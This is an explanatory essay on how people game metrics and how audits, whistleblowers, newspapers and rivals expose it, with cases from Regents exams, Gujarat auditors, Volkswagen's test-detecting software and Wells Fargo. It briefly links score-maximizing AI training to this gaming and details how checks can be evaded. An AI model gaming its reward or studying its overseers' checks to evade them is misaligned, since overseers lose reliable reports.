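These comparisons are only suggestive, because Holmstrom and Milgrom already knew of the patterns when they proposed the theory to explain them. Employers also have other reasons to avoid incentive pay. Gittleman and Pierce note that unions prefer standard rates, partly to prevent supervisors from playing favorites. Consistent with the theory, they found that performance pay, narrowly defined, was most common in sales, where output is easy to measure. *Job Characteristics, Employee Demographics, and the Cross-Section of Performance Pay* (Sockin, 2019) found that bonuses were larger and more common in jobs with many interpersonal tasks, which are presumably hard to measure, and smaller and rarer in routine jobs. That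 looks less favorable to the theory, but it may only mean that many of these bonuses depend on a supervisor's judgment.

Experiments that change how people are paid give stronger evidence. *Multitasking and Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Manthei and Sliwka, 2018) describes one in which piece rates in Chinese factories raised the quantity of output but significantly lowered its quality.

*Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) provides the most detailed case. It covers more than 30,000 small-business loan applications in the New England division of a large American bank. The bank had paid its loan officers fixed salaries for many years. In 2005, under pressure from competitors, it moved about half of them to 80% of their old salary plus a bonus. The bonus formula gave half the weight to the amount of money an officer lent, and a quarter each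 to the number of loans and the speed of decisions. The bank chose which officers to move based on which of two old computer systems held their personnel records. This was not strictly random, but the two groups' applications and loans had looked alike the year before.

Officers on the new scheme made 31% more loans, and their loans were 15% larger. The bank had hoped they would find new customers, but the number and quality of applications hardly changed. Instead, the officers approved more of the applicants they already had. In 17.4% of cases they approved more than the borrower had asked for, compared with about 3.5% under fixed salaries. The default rate rose by 24%. Combined with the extra lending, that implies roughly 60% more loans in default.

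Loan officers judge borrowers partly on hard information, such as credit scores, and partly on soft information, such as impressions from an interview. The loans approved under the new scheme looked as sound on paper as before, but credit scores carried nearly twice as much weight in these officers' decisions, and their own ratings of borrowers carried almost none. This closely resembles the two-task model, since the bank could count loans but could not easily measure how carefully an officer weighed an interview. The bank had tried to protect quality by denying the bonus to any officer if reviewers found more than 5% of that officer's approvals unsatisfactory. This evidently wasn't enough, perhaps because the files looked fine.

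The bank's risk-management division monitored the scheme every month. At the start of 2006 it reported the higher defaults and recommended ending the scheme, and managers returned everyone to fixed salaries. The correction took about a year, whereas Wells Fargo kept its sales quotas for years while employees opened accounts that customers hadn't requested. The New England bank was helped by defaults that appeared within months and that the officers couldn't hide, and it would have learned of the problem much later if its loans had taken ten years to fail.

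### Where weak incentives cost too much

A fixed wage protects unmeasured work only if people do that work without a bonus. If they do little work of any kind without one, the employer gives up the output a bonus would have produced and protects little in return.

Manthei and Sliwka studied a German retail bank where branch managers had divided a bonus pool by judgment alone. In a representative group of branches, the bank gave managers figures for the profit each employee brought in and told them to divide the pool by those figures. Profits in the larger branches rose by more than 5%, although the average bonus was only about 3.5% of quarterly salary. They think this happened because a manager with many subordinates can't watch each one closely, so subjective bonuses reward effort only weakly.

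The employees also gamed the change by contacting more customers before the new figures took effect, then apparently delaying the sales until they would count. The result still fits the two-task model, because the new figures covered profit on nearly all the bank's products and so left employees few other tasks to neglect. But profit figures don't measure whether the products suited the customers, so the gain to the bank may overstate the gain to everyone.

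English health care is a harder case. Strict targets there shortened waits but also did serious harm, while Scotland's weaker enforcement left waits longer. Neither country could get short waits without gaming just by adjusting the strength of the incentive.

### Where weak incentives are not available

The figures on bonuses also understate how strongly metrics affect employees. Someone on a fixed salary may still have a strong incentive to improve a metric if promotion or dismissal depends on it, as it did for the chief executives of English hospitals.

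Incentive pay is also concentrated among high earners, whose decisions matter most. ADP Research found that bonuses made up about 3.5% of gross pay overall but 25% for employees earning more than $250,000 a year. *Performance-related pay in the United States is becoming less prevalent* (Gittleman, 2014) reports that the share of working hours in jobs with performance pay fell from nearly half in 2001 to nearly two-fifths in 2013, while such pay shifted from low-wage toward high-wage jobs. In finance the share was 67%.

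Bénabou and Tirole argue in *Bonus Culture* that when firms compete for talented people, each raises performance pay, and employees shift effort away from long-term investment, risk management and cooperation. If only one firm cut its bonuses, it would lose its best staff to rivals, even if every firm would be better off with smaller bonuses. The New England bank adopted its scheme partly because other lenders in the area already had one. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that a legal cap on bonuses could help, though it might create distortions of its own.

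Sometimes no employer sets the incentive. *U.S. News* ranks American law schools by a published formula, and Ederer and colleagues describe how schools have gamed it. Some cut the number of full-time students to raise the median test score of those who remained, and some created make-work jobs for their graduates to improve their employment figures. A dean could pay every member of staff a fixed salary, but the school would still lose applicants if its rank fell. The same is true of any organization whose survival depends on a metric that others watch. Training an AI system to maximize a score also creates a strong incentive, with no equivalent of a fixed wage.

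## How far do audits reduce gaming?

An overseer who can't weaken an incentive can still check the numbers people report. An audit is a check by someone other than the person who reported the figure, usually on a sample of cases. In studies of several audits and related reforms, misconduct fell by only 8% in one case and misreporting almost disappeared in another.

### How New York's teachers inflated exam scores

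High school students in New York State take exams called the Regents. In the 2000s they had to pass five of them to graduate: English, mathematics, science, American history and world history. The main pass mark was 65 out of 100, though a 55 could still earn a lesser diploma that the state was phasing out. Teachers at the students' own schools graded the papers, including essays and other written answers that called for judgment.

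In mathematics and science, the state also required schools to regrade papers that scored between 60 and 64, just below passing, but not papers that had just passed. Regrading could therefore help a student who had failed by mistake, but it would seldom find papers that had passed by mistake.

*Manipulation in the Grading of New York's Regents Examinations* (Dee, Jacob and McCrary, 2011) counts how many students received each score in June 2009. In American history, 395 students in the state scored 64 and 6,412 scored 65, a pass mark. Away from the pass marks, neighboring scores were about equally common. For example, 3,957 students scored 76 and 3,987 scored 77. Students could hardly have aimed for exactly 65, because only the graders had the chart that converted points into a final score.

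Economists call a pile-up like this bunching, and its size shows roughly how many scores teachers raised. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues set aside the scores near each pass mark and fitted a smooth curve to the rest. The curve estimates how many students would have received each score near the pass mark if teachers had not raised any.

Suppose the curve predicts 1,000 students at each score from 60 to 65, but the records show only 500 at each score from 60 to 64 and 3,500 at 65, the pass mark. That is 2,500 fewer students than expected below the pass mark and the same number extra at it, so teachers probably raised about 2,500 scores. Those are 42% of the 6,000 scores in this range, but only 2.5% of all scores if 100,000 students took the exam.

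In the real data, about as many scores were missing below the pass marks as were in excess above them, as expected if teachers moved scores from one side to the other. The state centrally graded tests for younger pupils in New York City, and those scores showed no bunching at the cutoffs.

Dee and colleagues used this method to estimate that teachers in New York City inflated 44% of the scores near the cutoffs between 2004 and 2010, or about 6% of all scores in the five required subjects. The earlier paper estimated that 3% to 5% of passing scores statewide in June 2009 should have been fails, and 6% to 10% of those in the city. These overall shares are small because most students scored far from a pass mark.

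The practice was also nearly universal among the city's schools. Even a school at the 10th percentile for score inflation inflated about 24% of its borderline scores.

The schools' incentives explain little of this inflation. It was already common before federal and city officials began rating schools partly on Regents results. Schools that had missed their federal targets inflated 44.1% of borderline scores, and schools that had met them inflated 43.8%. In an experiment where some schools were offered bonuses of up to $3,000 per staff member for better results, those schools inflated scores slightly less than the others.

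Dee and colleagues conclude that teachers mostly wanted to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing. They inferred this partly by ruling out other explanations, so it is less certain than the finding that scores were inflated. But if it is right, weakening incentives would have done little in New York, because the teachers were not gaming the exam for their own pay.

### How the inflation ended

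State officials had known for years that schools graded generously. The Office of the New York State Comptroller's *Oversight of Scoring Practices on Regents Examinations* (2009) describes a review in which experienced teachers regraded more than 5,600 papers from June 2005. On one exam, the schools' scores were higher than the reviewers' on 80% of papers and lower on 5%. On another exam, they were higher on 58% and lower on 10%. A consultant had found the same pattern in papers from 2003–04.

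After the review, the education department wrote to the schools in the sample but required nothing of them, even where the discrepancies were large. It described the review as a training tool. About a tenth of the schools asked for papers never sent any. By the time of the Comptroller's report, the department had not completed another review.

Journalists succeeded where the official reviews had not. After a cheating scandal in Atlanta, reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* used New York's freedom of information law to obtain nearly a decade of scores (Andrews, 2016, *Test-score inflation can boost graduation rates but comes with consequences*). They asked the economists to analyze the data, and the newspaper published the findings on February 2, 2011.

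In May 2011 the state's Board of Regents ordered schools to stop regrading papers that had narrowly failed. That October it barred teachers from grading their own students' exams, starting in January 2013. The education department also proposed spending more than $2 million on extra spot checks, according to Education Week's *New N.Y. Measures Aim to Stop Cheating on High-Stakes Tests* (2011). New York City went further than the ban required by moving grading to central sites, where teachers from other schools graded the exams. It tried this in about half of its high schools in June 2012 and extended it to all of them by June 2013.

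The table gives the share of scores near the 65 mark that teachers in the city inflated.

| June exams | Rules in force | Schools that tried central grading in 2012 | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Own school grades and regrades | 73% | 62% |
| 2011 | Own school grades, no regrading | 17% | 13% |
| 2012 | Central grading in the trial schools only | 0.4% | 12% |
| 2013 | Central grading everywhere | About 0 | About 0 |

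About four-fifths of the inflation disappeared within months of the newspaper story, while teachers were still grading their own schools' papers. The ban on regrading removed the usual opportunity to raise a score. Publicity may have helped too, since every teacher now knew that outsiders could see the bunching. The trial gives cleaner evidence on central grading, because inflation vanished in the trial schools but barely changed in the others. The city had not chosen the trial schools at random, but their earlier results were similar to those of the other schools.

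Neither reform was strictly an audit. The state took the decision away from people who knew the students, rather than catching and punishing individual teachers. This worked better than reviewing their decisions afterwards had.

Central grading was expensive and unpopular. During the 2012 trial, before the state's ban took effect, the city could not find enough teachers to grade one round of history papers over a weekend, so schools graded their own. Chalkbeat's *Efforts to curb Regents exam score inflation hit a road bump* reports that an official said the surplus of narrow passes in history would probably persist. About a decade later the city returned most grading to students' own schools, though teachers still could not grade their own students. Chalkbeat's *NYC schools are once again cleared to grade their own students' Regents* reports that the teachers' union had pressed for the change,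 complaining that staff wasted days waiting for papers to arrive. Thomas Dee, one of the economists, expected the manipulation to return.

The state is now removing the main reason for it. Starting in 2027–28, students will no longer need to pass the exams to graduate, although most will still have to take them, according to Heyward's *NY students will still have to take Regents exams* (2026). The board is due to take its final vote on the regulations in June 2027, according to the Post-Journal's *New Role For Regents* (2026).

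### What inflation did to the students

The reforms let Dee and colleagues estimate how a raised score affected a student's later schooling. They compared students near the pass mark before and after 2011, and used students with higher scores to allow for other changes over time. Having a score raised increased a student's chance of graduating within four years by 16.7 percentage points. It also lowered the chance of taking the courses for an advanced diploma by an estimated 9.8 points, though the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 20 points.

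The two effects probably fell on different students. Of the students whose scores teachers would once have raised to a pass, roughly half retook the exam, passed within two years and graduated with an ordinary diploma. Another 23% would not have graduated either way. About 17% missed out on a diploma they would have received with a raised score. The remaining 10% or so passed on a later attempt and went on to the advanced courses, perhaps because they had to learn the basic material properly.

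Across the city, score inflation added about 1,000 graduates a year and raised the graduation rate in the sample from 75.6% to 76.6%. Ending it made the scores more accurate but left some students worse off. Whether ending it was better overall depends partly on what a diploma is worth when some holders have not met the standard, which the study could not measure.

### Changing who pays the auditor

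In New York the graders sympathized with the students. Commercial auditors often have a financial reason to be lenient, since the company they audit chooses and pays them. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when a regulator changes this arrangement.

The Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to hire private environmental auditors since 1996. Auditors could lose their certification for filing inaccurate reports, and factories could lose their water and electricity for failing to submit an audit. But a factory could often buy an audit for less than the cost of measuring its pollution, so some auditors were presumably making up their readings. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review.

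The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- They sent independent engineers, unannounced, to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, they tied the auditor's pay to accuracy.

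In the other half of the factories, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. Many of these were just below the limit, much as New York's scores collected just above 65. The new system cut such false readings by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

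Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest factories. This fits the regulator's habit of reserving its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. Accurate reports exposed those factories to penalties that false reports had helped them avoid.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so its results can't be used to separate their effects. Arithmetic suggests why random checks would help. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and engineers repeat one reading in five at random, the chance that they miss all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%. An auditor who falsifies a single reading escapes 80% of the time. Random checks are much better at catching habitual misreporting than a rare lie, so an overseer who fears one disastrous lie has to check nearly everything.

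India has since adopted part of the package nationally. In August 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued rules that require random assignment of environmental auditors to projects. The rules leave fees and how they are paid to later guidelines, and they do not require anyone to repeat a fixed share of the readings. If the guidelines let companies pay their auditors directly, some of the old conflict of interest could remain, although companies could no longer choose auditors for their leniency.

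### Village roads in Indonesia and town halls in Brazil

Audits of public spending have had smaller effects. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with government money. Such projects normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. In a randomly chosen group of villages, officials announced beforehand that auditors would certainly come.

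Olken measured theft by comparing what each village reported spending on its road with an independent estimate of the road's cost. Engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel they contained, and surveyors collected local prices and wages. The certainty of an audit reduced the missing share of spending from roughly 28% to roughly 19%. Inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money had little effect on average.

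Even a guaranteed audit therefore left about two-thirds of the losses in place. Inspection doesn't guarantee punishment, because an auditor who finds poor paperwork may still be unable to prove theft. Some officials also seem to have switched methods. In villages that expected an audit, relatives of the people running the project were more likely to get paid work on it, a favor that creates no irregularity in the accounts.

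In 2003, Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compares municipalities that the lottery had picked before with those facing a first audit, and reports 8% less corruption in the previously audited ones. Past audits also made later legal action, such as a prosecution, about 20% more likely. Avis, Ferraz and Finan attribute most of the reduction in corruption to politicians' fear of legal action, and less to their fear of losing votes.

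The 8% is not directly comparable with the results from Gujarat or Indonesia. Every municipality in the lottery already faced some risk of an audit, so the study measured only the lasting effect of having been audited. The lottery itself may have deterred corruption in every municipality, audited or not, and a comparison between municipalities would miss that effect.

### Repeated inspections of English police records

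These studies followed audits for a few years, or measured what remained after a single visit. Police crime records in England and Wales show what can happen when inspectors keep returning. A force that does not record a reported crime makes its area look safer and has fewer cases to solve, which is the same temptation Campbell described.

In 2014 the police inspectorate compared more than 10,000 reports from the public with the crimes that forces had recorded. Its report, *Crime-recording: making the victim count*, estimated that forces had failed to record 19% of the crimes reported to them, or over 800,000 a year. They had missed about a third of violent offenses and a quarter of sexual offenses. Pressure to meet targets explained some of this, as did poor training and heavy workloads.

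The inspectorate then examined each force's records, published a grade and returned to forces that had done badly. By its 2021/22 inspections, the share of reported crimes that forces failed to record had fallen from about 19% to about 8% in roughly seven years.

Every force was inspected, so there is no uninspected group to compare against, and the improvement can't all be credited to the inspectors. The statistics authority had withdrawn its quality mark from the police figures in 2014, and ministers had already abolished some national targets, which may also have helped. But a large government household survey, which asks people whether they have been victims of crime, provides independent support for the view that recording improved. After 2014 police-recorded violence rose steeply while the survey showed no comparable rise, which is what better recording would produce.

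Better recording also raised a force's crime count, so an honest force could appear to be failing. The published inspection grades helped to offset this by giving chief constables credit for accuracy.

### Why some audits worked and others didn't

The New York reviews and the Gujarat experiment both had independent people repeat a measurement, and both revealed widespread misreporting. New York's reviewers then sent a letter that required no action, whereas auditors in Gujarat could lose pay. Under the deterrence condition, a high chance of detection does little to deter misreporting when the penalty is close to zero.

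How auditors select cases also matters, because someone who knows which cases will be checked can report honestly on only those. The 20% of readings checked in Gujarat and the municipalities audited in Brazil were chosen at random. New York's sample was also mostly random, but schools could withhold their papers without consequence, and those with the most to hide had the strongest reason to do so.

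Independence is harder to secure than random selection. The people being audited must not be able to choose, pay or dismiss the auditor, and the auditor must have no other reason to be lenient. New York's education department met the first condition but perhaps not the second, since higher scores made its own schools look better. In England, nobody systematically audited the hospitals' waiting times while ministers were announcing improvements.

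### Gaming that an auditor would approve

All these audits relied on a second measurement that auditors could take or obtain: a fresh grading, a pollution reading, a sample of road, a record of a phone call. Where the original figure is accurate, a second measurement will only confirm it. If a teacher drills a class on the likely questions, an independent grader will award the same high score, however poorly it measures what the students know.

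Auditors also need to be able to recognize bad work. Reviewers at the New England bank probably missed the extra bad loans because a file could not show how carefully the officer had weighed an interview.

Statistical tests have a similar weakness, because each detects only a particular trace. Bunching appears only when people push figures just past a threshold. If New York's teachers had added five points to every paper, the distribution would have stayed smooth and the bunching test would have found nothing, though regrading would still have revealed the extra points. Dee and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses any bias that does not change abruptly at the cutoff. If the teachers had known about the test and wanted to avoid detection, they could have scattered the raised scores between 65 and 75.

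They apparently took no such precaution, perhaps because they did not think of themselves as cheating. Auditors in Gujarat likewise kept reporting figures just under the limit. Much of the evidence on how well audits work comes from people who made little effort to hide what they were doing, so it probably overstates how well they would work against someone who studied the auditor's methods first.

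## Who exposes the gaming that audits miss?

Engineers at the German carmaker Volkswagen studied the auditor's method before gaming it. From 2008 to 2015 the company sold diesel cars in the United States whose software recognized an official emissions test, kept the exhaust clean during it, and let pollution rise on the road. An official who repeated the test would have got the same clean result. University researchers with a budget of about $70,000 found the gap between test and road emissions while looking for something else.

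### How the software recognized a test

Diesel engines produce a lot of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, and the United States sharply tightened its limit on them in the 2000s. The US Department of Justice's *Second Superseding Indictment*, which charges six Volkswagen managers, alleges that staff realized in 2006 that they couldn't design a diesel that both met the new limit and attracted enough American buyers. Cutting these emissions either wears out the soot filter or uses up a fluid called AdBlue, which needs a large tank and regular refills. The company itself pleaded guilty in March 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars under false statements, according to the department's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*.

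In an official test, the car's wheels turn on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds. The main American schedule lasts 31 minutes and covers 11 miles. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues reverse-engineered the software in the cars' engine computers to work out how it used these schedules.

When the engine started, the software assumed the car was being tested. It then tracked the distance driven and compared it with what a car on each stored test schedule would have covered by that time. Suppose a schedule puts a car at 6 kilometers after ten minutes, and the software allows half a kilometer either way. A car that has gone 8 kilometers can't be on that schedule. Once a car had strayed from all the schedules (seven in one version, ten in a later one), the software switched to the dirtier road mode.

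The software was biased toward classifying driving as a test, because failing to detect a real test would have exposed the scheme, whereas a false detection only kept the car in its clean mode for longer than the designers intended. By 2012, parts of the exhaust system were failing, and engineers suspected the cause was that some cars were spending too long in the clean mode.

They fixed this by having the car start in road mode and adding a check on the steering wheel, which nobody turns during a test on rollers. In the code that Contag and colleagues reconstructed, the software ruled out certain tests if the wheel was held more than 20 degrees off center for about a second. According to the indictment, a senior manager approved the change in April 2013. Volkswagen installed it in new cars, and later in older ones during routine maintenance, telling regulators and customers that the update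 was an improvement.

### Why official testing missed it

Regulators publish their test schedules so that tests are fair and repeatable, but this also tells manufacturers exactly which conditions to prepare for. The recorded emissions were accurate for the half hour of the test, so checking them again could not reveal the gaming.

Regulators had seen this kind of cheating before Volkswagen. In the early 1990s General Motors sold Cadillacs that polluted more when the air conditioning was on, and emissions tests were always run with it off. Contag and colleagues report that the company paid an $11 million fine. But two years after the Volkswagen scandal broke, a researcher at West Virginia University (2017) pointed out that the United States still had no standard for testing cars on the road.

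The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, wanted to show European lawmakers that diesels could be clean. Because American emissions limits were stricter, the council paid engineers at West Virginia University to test European diesels sold in the United States. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers, puts the award at $69,387 in the talk *WVU Emissions Research and the VW Saga* and says that serendipity played a major role. In spring 2013 the team put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. They also drove one from Los Angeles to Seattle and back.

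| Car | Nitrogen oxides in California's laboratory | Nitrogen oxides on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | Within the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | Within the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Not tested there | At or below the limit, except in hills (about 10 times) |

Thompson, Carder and colleagues published these results in May 2014 in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, identifying the cars only by letters. The BMW's results showed that a diesel could stay clean in most ordinary driving, but Thompson and colleagues warned against generalizing from three cars. The team found a discrepancy that someone with more authority had to explain, and Thiruvengadam stresses that the team never found the software.

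### From a discrepancy to a confession

California's air regulator took over, working with the federal Environmental Protection Agency. It ran its own tests and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. Thiruvengadam quotes an email in which the Volkswagen manager responsible for American environmental compliance wrote to a colleague, "It should first be decided whether we are honest." According to the indictment, the managers chose to conceal the software while appearing to cooperate. They blamed driving patterns and technical faults, and offered fixes they knew would not work.

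The regulators then threatened not to certify the 2016 models, which Volkswagen could not sell without certification. On August 18, 2015, managers approved a script for concealing the cheating at a meeting with California officials. At the meeting the next day, an employee disobeyed instructions and explained that the cars treated their exhaust differently in the laboratory than on the road. The company formally admitted the cheating on September 3, about seven years after the first American sales and nine years after engineers began designing the software.

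Outside researchers, a determined regulator and an insider together exposed Volkswagen's scheme, and it isn't clear that any one of them could have done it alone. The researchers couldn't make the company answer questions, and although the regulator could, Volkswagen gave it false answers for more than a year.

About 585,000 of the cars were in the United States, and German prosecutors put the total at more than nine million. The affair has cost Volkswagen over €33 billion in fines and compensation, according to Euronews' *German court convicts four ex-Volkswagen managers of fraud in emissions scandal*.

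In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud. The former head of diesel development received four and a half years in prison, and the former head of drive electronics received two years and seven months (Connor, 2025, *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*). The other two received suspended sentences. Claims Journal reports that the judge reduced all the sentences because the prosecution had taken so long and said that many others at the company had taken part.

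None of this is final. Knauth (2026), in *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen*, reports that the convictions are under appeal and that the fifth and last large trial opened on November 24, 2026. It has six defendants and is scheduled to run until December 2028. The former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, denies wrongdoing, and the courts have repeatedly suspended his case because of his ill health. He agreed in 2021 to pay the company €11.2 million, but Bloomberg Law's *VW Loses Top Court Case Over Diesel Deal With Ex-CEO* (2025) reports a ruling that the shareholders' approval of that deal may be void. In October 2026 an appeal court ruled that the company's similar deal with Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi, was ineffective, according to ntv's *Gericht kippt VW-Vergleich mit Ex-Audi-Chef Stadler* (2026).

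### Employees who speak up

Many people could have exposed the software earlier. The indictment describes employees objecting in 2006, at a heated meeting in October 2007 and again before the steering-wheel change. Each time a manager overruled them, and they apparently didn't take their objections further. People at other companies knew too. IAV, an engineering firm that helped write the software, agreed to plead guilty and pay $35 million, according to the US Department of Justice.

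Employees expose more corporate fraud than auditors do. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who first revealed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them. The press and industry regulators, such as those for aviation or energy, each revealed 13%. Auditors revealed 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees financial markets, revealed 7%. These figures cover only frauds that somebody exposed, so they can't show which group would be best at finding the rest.

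Speaking up is usually bad for a career. Of the employees who spoke up and whom Dyck and colleagues could identify, 82% said they had lost their job, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Employees who speak up risk their salaries, while most of the benefit goes to strangers.

The US False Claims Act, which dates from the Civil War, changes this calculation by paying people who expose fraud against the government. The whistleblower files a secret lawsuit on the government's behalf and hands over the evidence. The Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over the case. A company that loses must pay up to three times what the government lost, plus a penalty for each false claim. The whistleblower receives 15% to 25% of the money recovered if the department joins the case, and 25% to 30% if it does not. If a hospital overcharged the government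 by $10 million and paid back three times that, the whistleblower would receive between $4.5 million and $7.5 million if the department had joined the case.

In the year to September 2025, settlements and judgments under the US False Claims Act exceeded $6.8 billion and whistleblowers filed 1,297 new cases, both records. The dollar total includes court judgments that companies can still appeal, so it overstates what the government has collected.

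The rewards seem to draw out people who would otherwise stay silent. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the act often applies because the government pays many of the bills, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, but so large a gap is hard to explain without the rewards.

The act covers only fraud against the government, however, and Volkswagen's cheating mainly harmed car buyers and people who breathed the exhaust. An engineer who reported the software in 2007 would probably have risked a career for little or no reward. In December 2015, Congress created a separate reward for reporting safety defects in cars. Six years later, Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer whom Hyundai had fired after Kim reported engine defects, received more than $24 million.

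### Newspapers

Reporters can expose gaming that officials already know about and have done little to stop. New York's education department had evidence of generous grading for years before the *Wall Street Journal* published its analysis. The *Los Angeles Times* reported on Wells Fargo's sales quotas well before regulators fined the bank.

Such scandals don't show how much misconduct the press deters. *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* (Jonas Heese, Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos and Caspar David Peter, 2022) measured this by tracking what happened at nearby facilities of listed companies after American local newspapers closed. It used penalties that government agencies imposed for violations, such as breaking pollution or workplace safety rules. After a closure, violations rose by 1.1% and total penalties by 15%, compared with facilities in places that kept their newspapers.

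Heese and colleagues tested whether local economic conditions explained the rise in violations and concluded that they did not. The test matters because newspapers often close in towns already in decline, where a struggling factory might cut corners anyway. Their figures include only violations that an agency caught. If agencies rely on newspapers for leads, they would catch fewer violations after a newspaper closes, and the true increase in misconduct would be larger than the figures show. Even so, most facilities behaved much as before, which suggests that one local newspaper is a modest check where other checks remain.

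### Countervailing power

In *American Capitalism* (1952), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that a powerful company is often restrained more by the powerful organizations it bargains with than by its competitors. Unions restrain large employers this way, and retail chains restrain large manufacturers. Galbraith called this countervailing power. The idea extends to any organized party whose interests oppose the gamer's and that is strong enough to resist.

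Such parties gain from finding the truth, so they can succeed where an official overseer fails. English ministers had reasons not to look closely at waiting times, but an insurer that accepts a false figure may have to pay for it later. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars. In 2012 it added a test in which the driver's side of the front bumper hits a barrier, and manufacturers strengthened their cars to pass. In 2016 the institute ran the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings on the driver's side, and only one of them did equally well. The manufacturers had improved the side that the institute tested. Insurers pay for injuries on both sides of a car, so they had a reason to test the passenger's side too.

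Union members see the work being done, and their union can protect them if they complain. In *Enforcing OSHA*, David Weil (1991) found that American safety inspectors visited unionized workplaces more often and examined them more thoroughly. University researchers usually have less at stake, but they can make a career by publishing a surprising discrepancy, and the company they embarrass can't fire them.

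Rivals have the expertise to take apart a competitor's product and stand to profit if it is discredited, but they may be hiding the same thing. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler on exhaust cleaning. The companies had agreed on matters such as the size of AdBlue tanks, and had assured one another that none would clean exhaust better than the law required. This case was separate from the test-cheating software. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission's policy of rewarding the first member to confess gave Daimler a reason to expose its rivals that competition alone had not.

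### How much gaming stays hidden

Gaming may look bounded partly because much of it goes undetected. An investigator can't count undetected fraud, but can estimate it from how much more fraud turns up when a group of companies suddenly comes under much closer scrutiny.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales did this in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023). The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the fraud at its client Enron, and all its other clients had to find new auditors. Those auditors had strong reasons to look hard at the books they inherited, as did journalists and investors. Suppose that fraud came to light at 9% of Andersen's former clients and at 3% of other companies over the same period. If fraud was equally common in both groups and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it, then ordinary scrutiny exposes only a third:

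share of fraud normally detected = 3% ÷ 9% = 1/3

The researchers' estimate from the real data was also about one third. They concluded that roughly 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in a given year, with a plausible range of 7% to 14%. They put the cost at about 1.6% of the companies' stock market value each year, or $830 billion in 2021.

If Andersen's clients were unusually dishonest, the method overstates how much fraud stays hidden. This is less of a worry because Theodore Eisenberg and Jonathan Macey had earlier found that Andersen's clients were no more likely than those of other large auditors to correct their published accounts. The method seems more likely to understate hidden fraud, since the new auditors presumably missed some frauds too. If they did, ordinary scrutiny catches less than a third of frauds.

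On this estimate, hidden fraud is about twice as common as detected fraud, but most large companies are still not committing fraud, so the apparent bound is at least partly real. However, the estimate covers only fraud, and lawful gaming can be far more widespread. After the Volkswagen scandal, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. A University of Michigan article reports that about 90% exceeded the emissions limit they had met in the laboratory, and that average emissions were more than six times the limit. Other manufacturers had not hidden their software the way Volkswagen had. They claimed that it fell under exemptions in the rules, some of which are legitimate.

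Very large harms should be harder to hide than false figures, because someone eventually notices missing money or injured patients. This is less true when the harm is spread thinly over many people. Thiruvengadam cites an estimate by MIT researchers that excess pollution from Volkswagen's cars would cause 1,200 or more premature deaths in Europe, but no doctor could have traced any one of those deaths to the software in a car.

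## Do penalties and reforms after a scandal stop the gaming?

For more than a decade Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, fired employees for gaming its sales targets, and for most of that time the gaming grew. It began to decline after a newspaper exposed it in 2013 and the bank slowed the growth of its targets. The first large fine didn't come until 2016. The bank, its directors and several regulators have published enough about the case to show roughly what each sanction did.

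### How staff met the quotas

Wells Fargo's strategy was cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers, such as a credit card to someone with a checking account. The bank measured this by the average number of products per household, which was 6.16 at the end of 2013. The metric was a reasonable proxy at first, since customers with several products were much more profitable.

Branches had daily quotas, and any shortfall was added to the next day's goal, according to Tayan's *The Wells Fargo Cross-Selling Scandal*. Bonuses could reach 15% to 20% of a personal banker's salary. But employees who admitted cheating mostly blamed the pressure to meet quotas and seldom mentioned bonuses, according to Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors produced with an outside law firm. Managers ranked staff against one another, and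 some employees lost their jobs or moved to other roles after missing their goals. Insiders called the targets "50/50 plans" because executives expected only half of the regions to meet them.

Staff forged signatures, opened accounts without asking customers, and created PINs to activate debit cards nobody had requested. Some opened accounts for family members. One branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts, and the manager's husband had 21.

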